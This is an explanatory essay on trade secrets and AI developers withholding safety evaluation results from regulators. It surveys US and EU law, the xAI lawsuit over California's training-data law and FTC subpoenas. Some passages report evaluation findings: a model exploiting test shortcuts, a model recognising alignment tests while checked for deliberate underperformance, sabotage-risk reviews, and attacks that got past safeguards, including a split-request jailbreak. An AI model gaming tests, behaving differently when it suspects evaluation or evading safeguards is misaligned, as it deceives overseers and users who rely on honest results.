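# Trade Secrets and the Withholding of AI Safety Evaluation Results from Regulators

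## Safety evaluations and the three audiences for their results

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behavior, usually before release and often again afterwards. They check whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards withstand attack. A safety evaluation result consists of a test's finding and the evidence for it. Developers treat some of this evidence as trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Regulators in the European Union and some US states need some of the same evidence to judge how dangerous the models are. Whether secrecy justifies withholding a result depends on who requests it and which part they request.

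Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", meaning a chemical or biological one. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the next threshold, at which it would replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public document describing the model and its tests, reports both judgments. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly.

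The public thus learned the conclusion and many scores. Outside testers, including the nonprofit METR, ran their own assessments. The card's section on training data describes the data only in general terms, as a "proprietary mix" that Anthropic had cleaned and filtered, made up of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models.

An earlier case shows that publishing results and releasing a model are separate decisions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company decided against general release, offered access to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and gave the model to outside groups, including government organizations, for testing. Anthropic still published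 the card, so anyone could read about the model's capabilities even though very few people could use it.

### What a safety evaluation produces

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation in its glossary as a single test or measurement, and an assessment as the broader judgment that draws on evaluations, documents and interviews. People loosely use "the results" to refer to several layers of material, and a developer may be willing to publish one but keep another secret.

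The conclusion is the least detailed part of a safety evaluation's results, a sentence or two stating that the model has crossed one threshold but not another, or that the risk is low. Most readers want little else, and publishing it gives competitors almost nothing they can use.

Evaluation scores are less informative without the thresholds used to judge them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expert teams used the model in an exercise on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but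 objected that readers could not tell what number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can see scores rise from one model to the next but cannot check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Each score depends on elicitation, the method testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Testers run the model inside a "harness", software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. They also set a budget of time and computing. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the largest budget. A low score from a weak setup is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and a reader who does not know the setup cannot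 tell whether the score reflects a safe model or a poor test.

Readers need to know roughly what the test questions involve, since some contain errors or have no solution. But if the questions circulate, they can end up in a later model's training data, and that model may then score well from memory. For this reason, OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks.

Transcripts record each step the model took and, where testers have it, the model's intermediate reasoning. Reviewing them can substantially change a headline result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once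 METR discounted them.

Transcripts can also cast doubt on a reassuring result without reversing it. Apollo Research, another testing group, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might block its deployment. The model answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognized an alignment test in 52% of those samples and in none of the comparison samples. That makes it harder to say how the model would behave when it saw no sign of a test.

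Some test results make little sense without facts about training and computing power, though these facts are not test results in the ordinary sense. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One rival explanation for faster progress was that the company had been scaling up its computing power more quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with its researchers, and that METR confidently ruled that explanation out. The same figures would be valuable to a competitor.

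A developer can easily publish the conclusion of a safety evaluation, but the conclusion alone proves little. Developers tend to have the most reason to protect the material that would let someone check it, such as the elicitation method, the transcripts and the training record.

### The regulator, the independent evaluator and the public

A regulator needs evaluation results to decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether a model calls for intervention. The results must give it enough evidence to be able to disagree with the developer. In the EU this is the job of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Regulators can also receive material that the public cannot. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* distinguishes public disclosure, which raises real concerns about reverse engineering and competitive harm, from confidential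 disclosure to an authority with a legal duty to keep the information secret. Arguments against publication are often weak when applied to confidential disclosure to a regulator.

An independent evaluator is an outside body, other than a regulator, that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. It needs results to judge whether the developer's own testing was good. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the task as helping to confirm that internal tests effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks. OpenAI has outsiders run their own evaluations, review the company's methods, or try the model on real tasks from their field of expertise.

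AI developers sometimes give outside evaluators extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

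Evaluators, unlike regulators, cannot compel companies to cooperate. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described safety testing as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation. Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which now commits them to engage outside evaluators for many new models. Even so, the developer's contract with the evaluator determines what the evaluator may publish.

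The public needs results to decide whether to trust a product, check other people's research, and judge whether the developer and the regulator are doing their jobs. It is also the only audience that nobody can screen, and it includes rival developers and people looking for help with an attack as well as customers, journalists and academics. Public disclosure reaches all of them and ends the information's protection as a trade secret.

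### Why a developer's own summary may not be enough

Anthropic reports that its own staff ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1. The developer also writes the thresholds, which can be vague. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including Anthropic, sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The party with the most to lose from a bad result therefore designs the test, runs it and words the finding, though none of this implies bad faith.

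The best evidence on what a summary can leave out comes from cases where an outsider has read both versions. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed, and gave METR a private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded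 much more certain than the evidence behind it.

Earlier reviews by METR support the same conclusion, though they differ in severity. In March, after reading an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. During the review, Anthropic sent METR a revised report, and METR expected the public version to be changed to match.

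In May, METR (2026) was harsher about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

All these examples involve Anthropic, largely because it has let an outsider read its reports and publish criticism of them. They provide little evidence of how well other companies' summaries would withstand similar scrutiny. METR also accepted the headline judgment in both March and November. The outside review mostly changed the assessment of how much confidence that judgment deserved and how close the model was to a threshold, which a regulator would want to know when deciding whether to intervene.

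### Why developers keep results secret

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

Tests of safeguards show the danger of misuse most clearly. While testing GPT-5.5, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and they built software to apply it automatically. OpenAI needs the details to fix the weakness, but publishing them before the fix would give attackers a working tool. Publishing a transcript in which a model without safeguards explains a step in making a pathogen would carry a similar danger.

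Competition is the other reason, and it accounts for the heaviest redactions so far. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is commercial, but it may also involve safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down. On that view, helping a rival go faster also adds to the risk. The redactions meant that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

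Commercial value and danger are separate reasons for withholding information, and they call for different treatment. A recipe for a pathogen, for example, may be too dangerous to publish even if it is worth nothing to a competitor. Trade-secret law concerns commercial value, so a developer that withholds information because it is dangerous needs a different justification. That justification may carry little weight with a regulator whose job is to assess the danger.

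### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes over evaluation results often conflate three legal questions: whether the information is a trade secret, whether a regulator may demand it, and whether the regulator may then publish it. An answer to one does not settle the others. The training metrics that Anthropic showed METR could well be trade secrets, but a regulator might still have the power to demand them, though no right to release them. Information that is not a trade secret may also be protected from publication, because regulators must protect confidential business information, a wider class of commercial material.

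As of December 2026, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have no general right under EU or California law to withhold information a regulator can lawfully require merely because it is a trade secret, though both restrict what the regulator may publish. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that EU rules, enforceable since August 2026, cover the testing itself more extensively, while California relies mainly on published safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which is broadly similar to California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

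## When an evaluation result is a trade secret

Trade-secret law applies the same test to safety evaluation results, such as a score on a biology benchmark, as it does to a recipe or a customer list. A risk report will usually contain some information that passes the test and some that fails it, so a claim that "the report" is a trade secret is not specific enough to assess.

### The legal tests

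In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types" of financial, business, scientific and technical information. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, breaks that definition into elements. The information must be secret, meaning that other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because those other people don't have it. "Proper means" include arriving at the same idea independently and taking apart a product bought on the open market.

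Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that defines a trade secret in almost the same way as federal law. California's version omits the requirement that others could not readily find out the information. An owner there does not have to prove this at the start, though an opponent can still argue as a defense that the information was easy to find out.

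Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three requirements for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who "normally deal with the kind of information in question". It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that this definition follows the precise wording of Article 39.2 of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. TRIPS requires governments to give owners a way to stop others from dishonestly acquiring, using or disclosing such information.

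US and EU law differ over whose knowledge determines whether information is secret. Under US law, it is the knowledge of people who could gain economically from the information, and under EU law, that of the specialists who handle it. For a method of testing AI models, those specialists include rival developers, academics and testing organizations such as METR. If all of them know a technique, it is not secret under the Directive, even if no customer knows it. A US court would probably reach the same result, because rival developers are the people best placed to profit from the technique.

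The difference over value may matter more. Under a recital to the Directive (an introductory paragraph that guides its interpretation), information has commercial value if, for example, its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's financial interests or ability to compete. The US definitions contain nothing so explicit about harm to the holder, which affects whether merely embarrassing results qualify as trade secrets.

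In both the US and the EU, a new combination of familiar parts can qualify as a trade secret. The US federal definition lists compilations, and the EU Directive covers information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components". A company could therefore claim a testing setup built entirely from public tools, as long as outsiders do not know how it combined them.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, writes that virtually any information can qualify as a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason. Hattingh's examples for AI companies include training data, computing power, research ideas and business strategies. The general definitions do not exclude safety information, although legislatures sometimes exclude it in particular fields. Hattingh cites a California statute that exempts certain health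 and safety data from trade secret protection.

### Six items from one risk report

A hypothetical company is about to release a new model. Its internal risk report concludes that the model falls below the company's threshold for biological weapons. On a private test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 48% without special preparation and 71% with software, prompts and retry rules that the report describes. An annex contains the test's 400 questions, which the company paid biologists to write and has never published. The report also gives the exact amount of computing power used in training. It records that users who split a forbidden request across several messages get an answer one time in five, and that three attempted fixes have not helped.

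The company plans to publish the conclusion and share everything else only with a small group of staff. The table gives the likely answers under US and EU law.

| Item | Unknown to those who could use it? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonable steps? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | No, once published | Very little | No, once published | Not a trade secret |
| Score on the biological-risk test | Yes, while the test stays private | Doubtful, and weaker after release | Yes | Doubtful |
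| Method of drawing out ability | Yes, where it departs from published methods | Yes | Yes | Probably qualifies |
| Held-out test questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably qualify |
| Training compute | Exact figure yes, rough range often not | Exact figure probably | Yes | Exact figure probably qualifies |
| Unresolved safety failure | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Doubtful, and may need splitting |

The conclusion might have had a better claim to being a trade secret before it was published. Hattingh argues that the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability can be a trade secret, if the company treats it as one and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview is a plausible example. If Anthropic had not disclosed it, rivals would not have known that such a capability was achievable. But the invented company's conclusion is that its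 model has *not* reached a threshold, which is much less useful to rivals.

The score is harder to classify. A rival that sees only "71%" and not the questions learns little. Once the model is on sale, the rival can run its own biology tests on it and learn roughly the same thing by proper means. Before release, though, the score could show how far ahead the company is, and a rival might change its training plans or launch date in response. A reasonable claim to secrecy can therefore become weak as soon as the model is released. Publishing both scores would reveal slightly more than publishing one, because the gap between 48% and 71% shows that better preparation raises the score considerably.

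The company's best claim is probably to its method of drawing out the model's ability. Methods, techniques and processes are standard subjects of trade-secret protection, and a rival could build this one into a product, since software that helps a model troubleshoot a dangerous experiment may also help it with ordinary laboratory work. But the company would have difficulty showing that the method is secret, because developers and academics have published a great deal about how to give models tools and let them retry. It would have to identify what it does differently.

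AI companies also have few other ways to protect this kind of work. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that to be patented, an invention must be more than an abstract idea and specific enough to define in an application. Much of the progress in AI comes instead from better data, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and accumulated know-how. Trade-secret law can protect these, but only while the company keeps them from the public.

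The 400 questions pass the test fairly easily. A rival could use them to evaluate its own models without paying biologists, or train on them to inflate its score. Publishing them would also make them unreliable for the company's own later tests. If an outside evaluator had written the questions and let the company use them under contract, however, the secret would ordinarily belong to the evaluator. The company could not then claim it as its own, although the contract might still require the company to keep the questions confidential.

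A rival that knows exactly how much compute a company used to train a model can compare it with the model's capabilities to judge how efficient the company's training is. The claim to secrecy is weaker for a rougher figure. Outsiders can often estimate training compute from what a company says about its chips and spending, and a company that falls under a law because its model exceeds a compute threshold has already revealed that the figure is above that threshold.

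Reasonable steps are mostly routine precautions. In a court case discussed below, the AI company xAI listed confidentiality agreements for all employees, storage locations known only to those who need them, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated breaches. The invented company does not need all of these, but it would struggle to show it had taken reasonable steps if it had emailed the report to its whole staff or given it to a tester with no duty of confidence. Disclosing the report in confidence to a regulator or evaluator is consistent with reasonable steps.

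### Results that are damaging rather than useful

The unresolved failure is secret and the company guards it, so only its value is in dispute. If it became public, customers might leave, investors might sell and a regulator might intervene. The company would certainly lose money, but it is much less clear that avoiding such a loss is the kind of value trade-secret law protects. The statutes do not settle the point directly.

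The company can make a respectable argument from the text of the federal definition. As the Ninth Circuit sets it out for juries, the definition requires that the information be unknown to other people who could profit from disclosing or using it, but not that those people be competitors. An investor who learned of the failure early could sell before the share price fell, and a rival's sales team could describe it to customers. Companies have also made very broad trade secret claims before. Hattingh mentions cigarette ingredients, fracking chemicals and the workforce diversity figures of listed companies. With the diversity figures, at least, the companies may well have feared public criticism more than imitation.

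A stronger argument relies on knowledge of what does not work, which lawyers call negative know-how. Hattingh includes it among the information that AI companies may be able to protect. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act also includes it, because long and expensive research proving that a process fails could be of great value to a competitor. The company's notes on its three failed fixes fit that description. A rival facing the same attack could skip all three and save months of work. Even the description of the attack could help the rival check its own models, because models built in similar ways may share weaknesses.

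However, keeping a defect secret does little for the purpose that trade-secret law is supposed to serve. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives the conventional account of that purpose, which is that companies will not invest in new products if they cannot protect the methods and information that make them innovative. Hiding a weak safeguard from the people who rely on it protects no such investment. The motion also cites a California decision that describes the relevant value as value to a competitor. If the prospect of losing customers were enough to qualify information as a trade secret, manufacturers could claim any serious defect as one by keeping quiet about it, and their claim would be stronger the worse the defect was.

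Suppose a rival could read the company's file on the failure but could never tell customers, investors, regulators or the press about it. The rival would still pay for the notes on the failed fixes, and probably something for the description of the attack. It would pay almost nothing to learn that the safeguard fails one time in five, because the main use of that fact is to tell it to other people.

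No statute contains this test, and a court might not adopt it, but it fits the purpose of the law better than a rule that protects all bad news. It suggests treating the parts of the report's entry separately. In the United States, the technical notes probably qualify as a trade secret, but the existence and rate of the failure probably do not. The answer is less certain in the EU, where a company could argue that losing customers harms its "financial interests" within the meaning of the recital. But a recital cannot replace the requirements of Article 2, so the company would still have to show that the information has commercial value *because* it is secret.

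The split does not always work, because a description specific enough to be informative sometimes gives away the technique. The danger of misuse may be a separate reason to delay publishing the attack.

Doubtful items matter in practice because companies are the first to decide whether they qualify as trade secrets. As Hattingh points out, a trade secrecy claim is often settled only in court, and until then companies have an incentive to treat anything that might qualify as if it did.

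### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

None of the court rulings discussed here decides whether a safety evaluation result is a trade secret. The closest current dispute concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop their models. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. The law has no exception for trade secrets.

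xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. Its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Its constitutional theory was that forcing it to publish trade secrets without compensation amounted to a taking of its property. It also made free-speech and vagueness arguments.

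In its motion, xAI claimed that the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods for cleaning them were trade secrets. It argued that rivals who learned the sources would immediately acquire any data they were missing, that the sizes would help them find gaps in their own training, and that the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thought most useful. As an example, xAI said that many developers might train on legal data from court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source could gain an advantage.

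Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that the court accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". The problem was that xAI had mostly described the industry and said little about itself. The judge criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

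PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account of the court's reasoning. Courts in the Ninth Circuit expect a company to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It also acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". The judge therefore found that xAI was unlikely to win on this claim as pleaded. The ruling leaves xAI free to return with specific evidence, and it does not establish that dataset summaries can never contain trade secrets.

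The summaries that xAI and its competitors had already published did not help xAI's case. The day after suing, xAI posted a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that if the attorney general accepts such general summaries as sufficient, it becomes much harder to claim that compliance necessarily exposes anything valuable. xAI replies that California might demand more. That worry has some basis, since the statute does not define how detailed a "high-level" summary must be.

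xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still publish their summaries. California maintains on appeal that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to reveal. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. The appeal concerns temporary relief only, so the decision may leave the trade-secret claim unresolved. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, which notes that the company now calls itself SpaceXAI, describes the free-speech argument as the larger threat to other transparency laws.

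### Summaries and detailed results

The case gives some support to a distinction commentators had already drawn. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that secrecy is easier to claim for "nuts and bolts" information, because a competitor can copy it directly. A developer with a valuable new rule for filtering data, for example, could say publicly that it filters its data without exposing the rule.

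The same approach would work for much of the invented risk report. The company could say that it gave the model laboratory software and repeated attempts, and that this raised the score from 48% to 71%. Readers would learn that preparation mattered a great deal, and rivals would not get the code or the prompts. The code and the 400 questions have a far better claim to protection. AB 2013 does not require anything close to that level of detail. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the appeal, stresses that the law does not require developers to hand over datasets, identify proprietary algorithms or reveal source code. Musser expects some later disclosure laws to require enough detail to threaten genuine trade secrets.

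Even a short disclosure can reveal a trade secret, however. In a 2025 article, Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone, so a single sentence could give it away. The level of detail is a useful first indication, but ten pages on a standard benchmark might reveal nothing secret. It matters more what a competent rival could do with the information.

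Judge Bernal's ruling also suggests that a developer claiming evaluation results as a trade secret would have to identify the part of its method that rivals lack and explain what they would gain from it. Calling its testing "proprietary" would not be enough. The invented company could probably meet this requirement for its harness or private questions, but it could not do so for its published conclusion.

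One passage in xAI's motion could be used against developers who want to keep their headline scores secret. To show that AB 2013 did little for consumers, xAI argued that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about the data behind it. It pointed to test results it already publishes, including results on political bias and on how its models respond when asked to give a wrong answer. A developer that publishes good scores to win customers' trust will find it hard to argue that its bad scores are valuable only to competitors, though it could try to distinguish the tests xAI cited from tests for biological weapons.

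## Why trade-secret status does not by itself justify refusing a regulator

Trade-secret status does not by itself entitle a developer to withhold an evaluation result from a regulator. A developer might argue that it may refuse because handing over the result would destroy the secret or misappropriate it, meaning wrongly acquire, use or disclose it. The argument is attractive because owners can usually keep other people away from their property. But giving a trade secret to a regulator usually does neither, and even if it did, a right to refuse would not follow.

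### Testing the argument

Some results, such as the invented company's private test questions, are probably trade secrets, and others are not. A regulator can often decide later which results are trade secrets, because the validity of its demand seldom depends on this.

Information stops being secret when the people who could exploit it generally know it. If a developer gives information to a regulator whose staff are legally forbidden to pass it on, its rivals learn nothing. Under a recital in the European Union's trade secrets Directive, for example, public authorities remain bound by their duties of confidentiality over whatever trade secret holders give them.

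Giving trade secrets to an agency is riskier when the law lets the agency publish them. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a law firm's note for AI companies, explains that the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal staff to reveal companies' secrets, but only if the disclosure is "not authorized by law". The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may reveal pesticide formulas even when they are trade secrets. A developer facing such an agency has good reason to worry, but its objection is to the agency's power to publish, and a limit on publication would address it.

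The charge of misappropriation is even weaker. Under Article 3(2) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) also preserves rules that require companies to disclose information, "including trade secrets", to public authorities for reasons of public interest. In the United States, section 1833(a) of the United States Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* chapter rules out private lawsuits under that chapter over "any otherwise lawful activity conducted by a governmental entity", whether federal, state or local.

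The word "lawful" matters because none of these provisions gives a regulator the power to demand anything. That power has to come from another statute, such as the EU AI Act. An agency that broke into a developer's servers without authority could not rely on these provisions. If the developer hands the result over voluntarily, it has consented, so there is no misappropriation.

Trade-secret law gives owners a right to sue. Section 1836 of the federal trade secrets statute lets the owner of a misappropriated secret bring a civil action, and Article 4 of the Directive requires EU countries to offer similar remedies. A privilege is a different right, which lets someone refuse a demand that would otherwise bind them. A homeowner can sue a trespasser but cannot turn away police officers who have a valid search warrant. Neither the federal statute nor the Directive contains a privilege against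 a regulator.

California law comes closest to letting a developer refuse a regulator on trade-secret grounds. The state's Evidence Code gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse to disclose it, unless upholding the privilege would help to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A developer could claim this privilege against some demands in California. It would then have to explain why hiding evidence that a model is dangerous from the authority responsible for addressing that danger was not an injustice. That would be difficult if the authority had offered to keep the evidence confidential.

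### How courts handle secrets

Courts rarely let a party in a lawsuit withhold information just because it is a trade secret. US federal courts usually issue a protective order, which sets out who may see the documents and what they may do with them. For example, a judge might let the opposing party's lawyers and an outside expert read a company's source code, but not the opposing party's engineers.

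In cases about trade secrets themselves, the United States Code requires the court to make whatever orders are necessary and appropriate to preserve confidentiality. Before the court directs anyone to disclose information that the owner says is secret, it must let the owner explain under seal why the information should stay confidential, but the owner cannot veto the disclosure.

Article 9 of the EU Directive works similarly. Participants in a trade secrets case may not use or disclose information the court has identified as confidential, even after the case ends. The court can restrict documents to a small group, which a recital says should include at least one person from each party, as well as the lawyers. Gauci mentions that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted similar "confidentiality rings" in competition cases.

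These rules weaken the case for refusing a regulator. In litigation, a company may have to show its secrets to an opponent, sometimes a direct competitor. A regulator does not build rival models and has less use for the information, so a company needs some special reason to claim that confidentiality safeguards good enough for a competitor are inadequate for a regulator.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a credit-scoring company had cited trade secrecy when it declined to explain an automated decision to the person affected. As Gauci recounts, the court held that secrecy was not a blanket ground for refusal and that an authority or a court, rather than the company, must decide what the law protects. The case concerned an individual's request under data protection law, so it does not directly govern the AI Office. But an authority can decide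 what the law protects only if it sees the disputed information.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

In the late 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the insulation industry and subpoenaed Owens-Corning Fiberglas, Johns-Manville and CertainTeed. The companies produced ordinary documents but withheld those they said contained trade secrets. The FTC promised them ten days' notice before it showed a document to any outsider, or as much notice as it could reasonably give if a court or Congress asked for it. The companies then handed over some more documents but withheld the rest while seeking stronger guarantees.

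In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the D.C. Circuit enforced the FTC's subpoenas and struck out extra safeguards that a lower court had added. One judge would have kept the safeguards but agreed with much of the rest of the ruling.

The court never decided whether the documents contained trade secrets. It thought that question could wait until somebody asked the FTC to release them, partly because "today's trade secret easily can become tomorrow's common knowledge". It said a judge reviewing a subpoena asks three questions, none of which concerns the documents' commercial value: whether the inquiry is within the agency's authority, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant.

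On October 14, 2026, the FTC used a similar power against frontier developers when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that lets the agency gather evidence before any lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents and safeguarding practices, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to the press (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

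OpenAI replied publicly that it would "engage constructively" with the FTC, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

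Evaluation results could easily fall within these demands. The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive conduct, and a company deceives its customers if it advertises strong safeguards while its own tests show that they fail. For the invented company, the finding that a request split into parts gets a forbidden answer one time in five would be central evidence.

The FTC must keep most of what it collects in this way confidential. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or privileged or confidential commercial information, though it may share them with certain officials. When the FTC obtains documents by compulsion, the United States Code requires a named custodian to take possession of them, and only authorized FTC staff may examine them without the company's consent. After the case ends, the company can ask for most of its originals back. Nobody can use the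 Freedom of Information Act, the main federal law on public access to government records, to force the FTC to release the documents.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, an outside evaluator. Outside evaluators hold confidential material that developers have shown them, and under the United States Code the FTC can demand documents from "any person" who may have relevant ones. A confidentiality agreement between METR and a developer would not ordinarily defeat a valid demand. Regulators can therefore also seek a developer's results from an evaluator that has received them.

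### Leaks, hacks and onward sharing

Developers have better objections than ownership alone. One is that a regulator may try to keep a secret and fail. A leak could do serious harm because it cannot be undone. A leaked file on a model's training might give a rival the results of years of work, and punishing the official who leaked it would not repair the damage.

Hackers can also steal secrets from a regulator that has done nothing wrong. In 2016 intruders broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders profited from company announcements that were not yet public. An agency holding evaluation files from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target, particularly if the files described unfixed weaknesses in the models' safeguards.

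These dangers affect how a developer should hand over a result more than whether it should. A regulator can read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and take notes on the conclusions. US law already allows for something like this, since the FTC by default inspects demanded documents at the company's principal place of business. A regulator can also request only what it needs. To judge whether a safeguard works, for instance, it may need to see an attack demonstrated but not to keep a copy of the software.

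A developer with specific evidence of poor security at an agency would have a stronger case for delay. In *Owens-Corning* the court presumed that the agency would act in good faith "until evidence appears to the contrary", and a recent breach might count as such evidence, at least about the agency's safeguards. A breach would justify asking for better protection before handing over the results, but a permanent refusal would be harder to defend.

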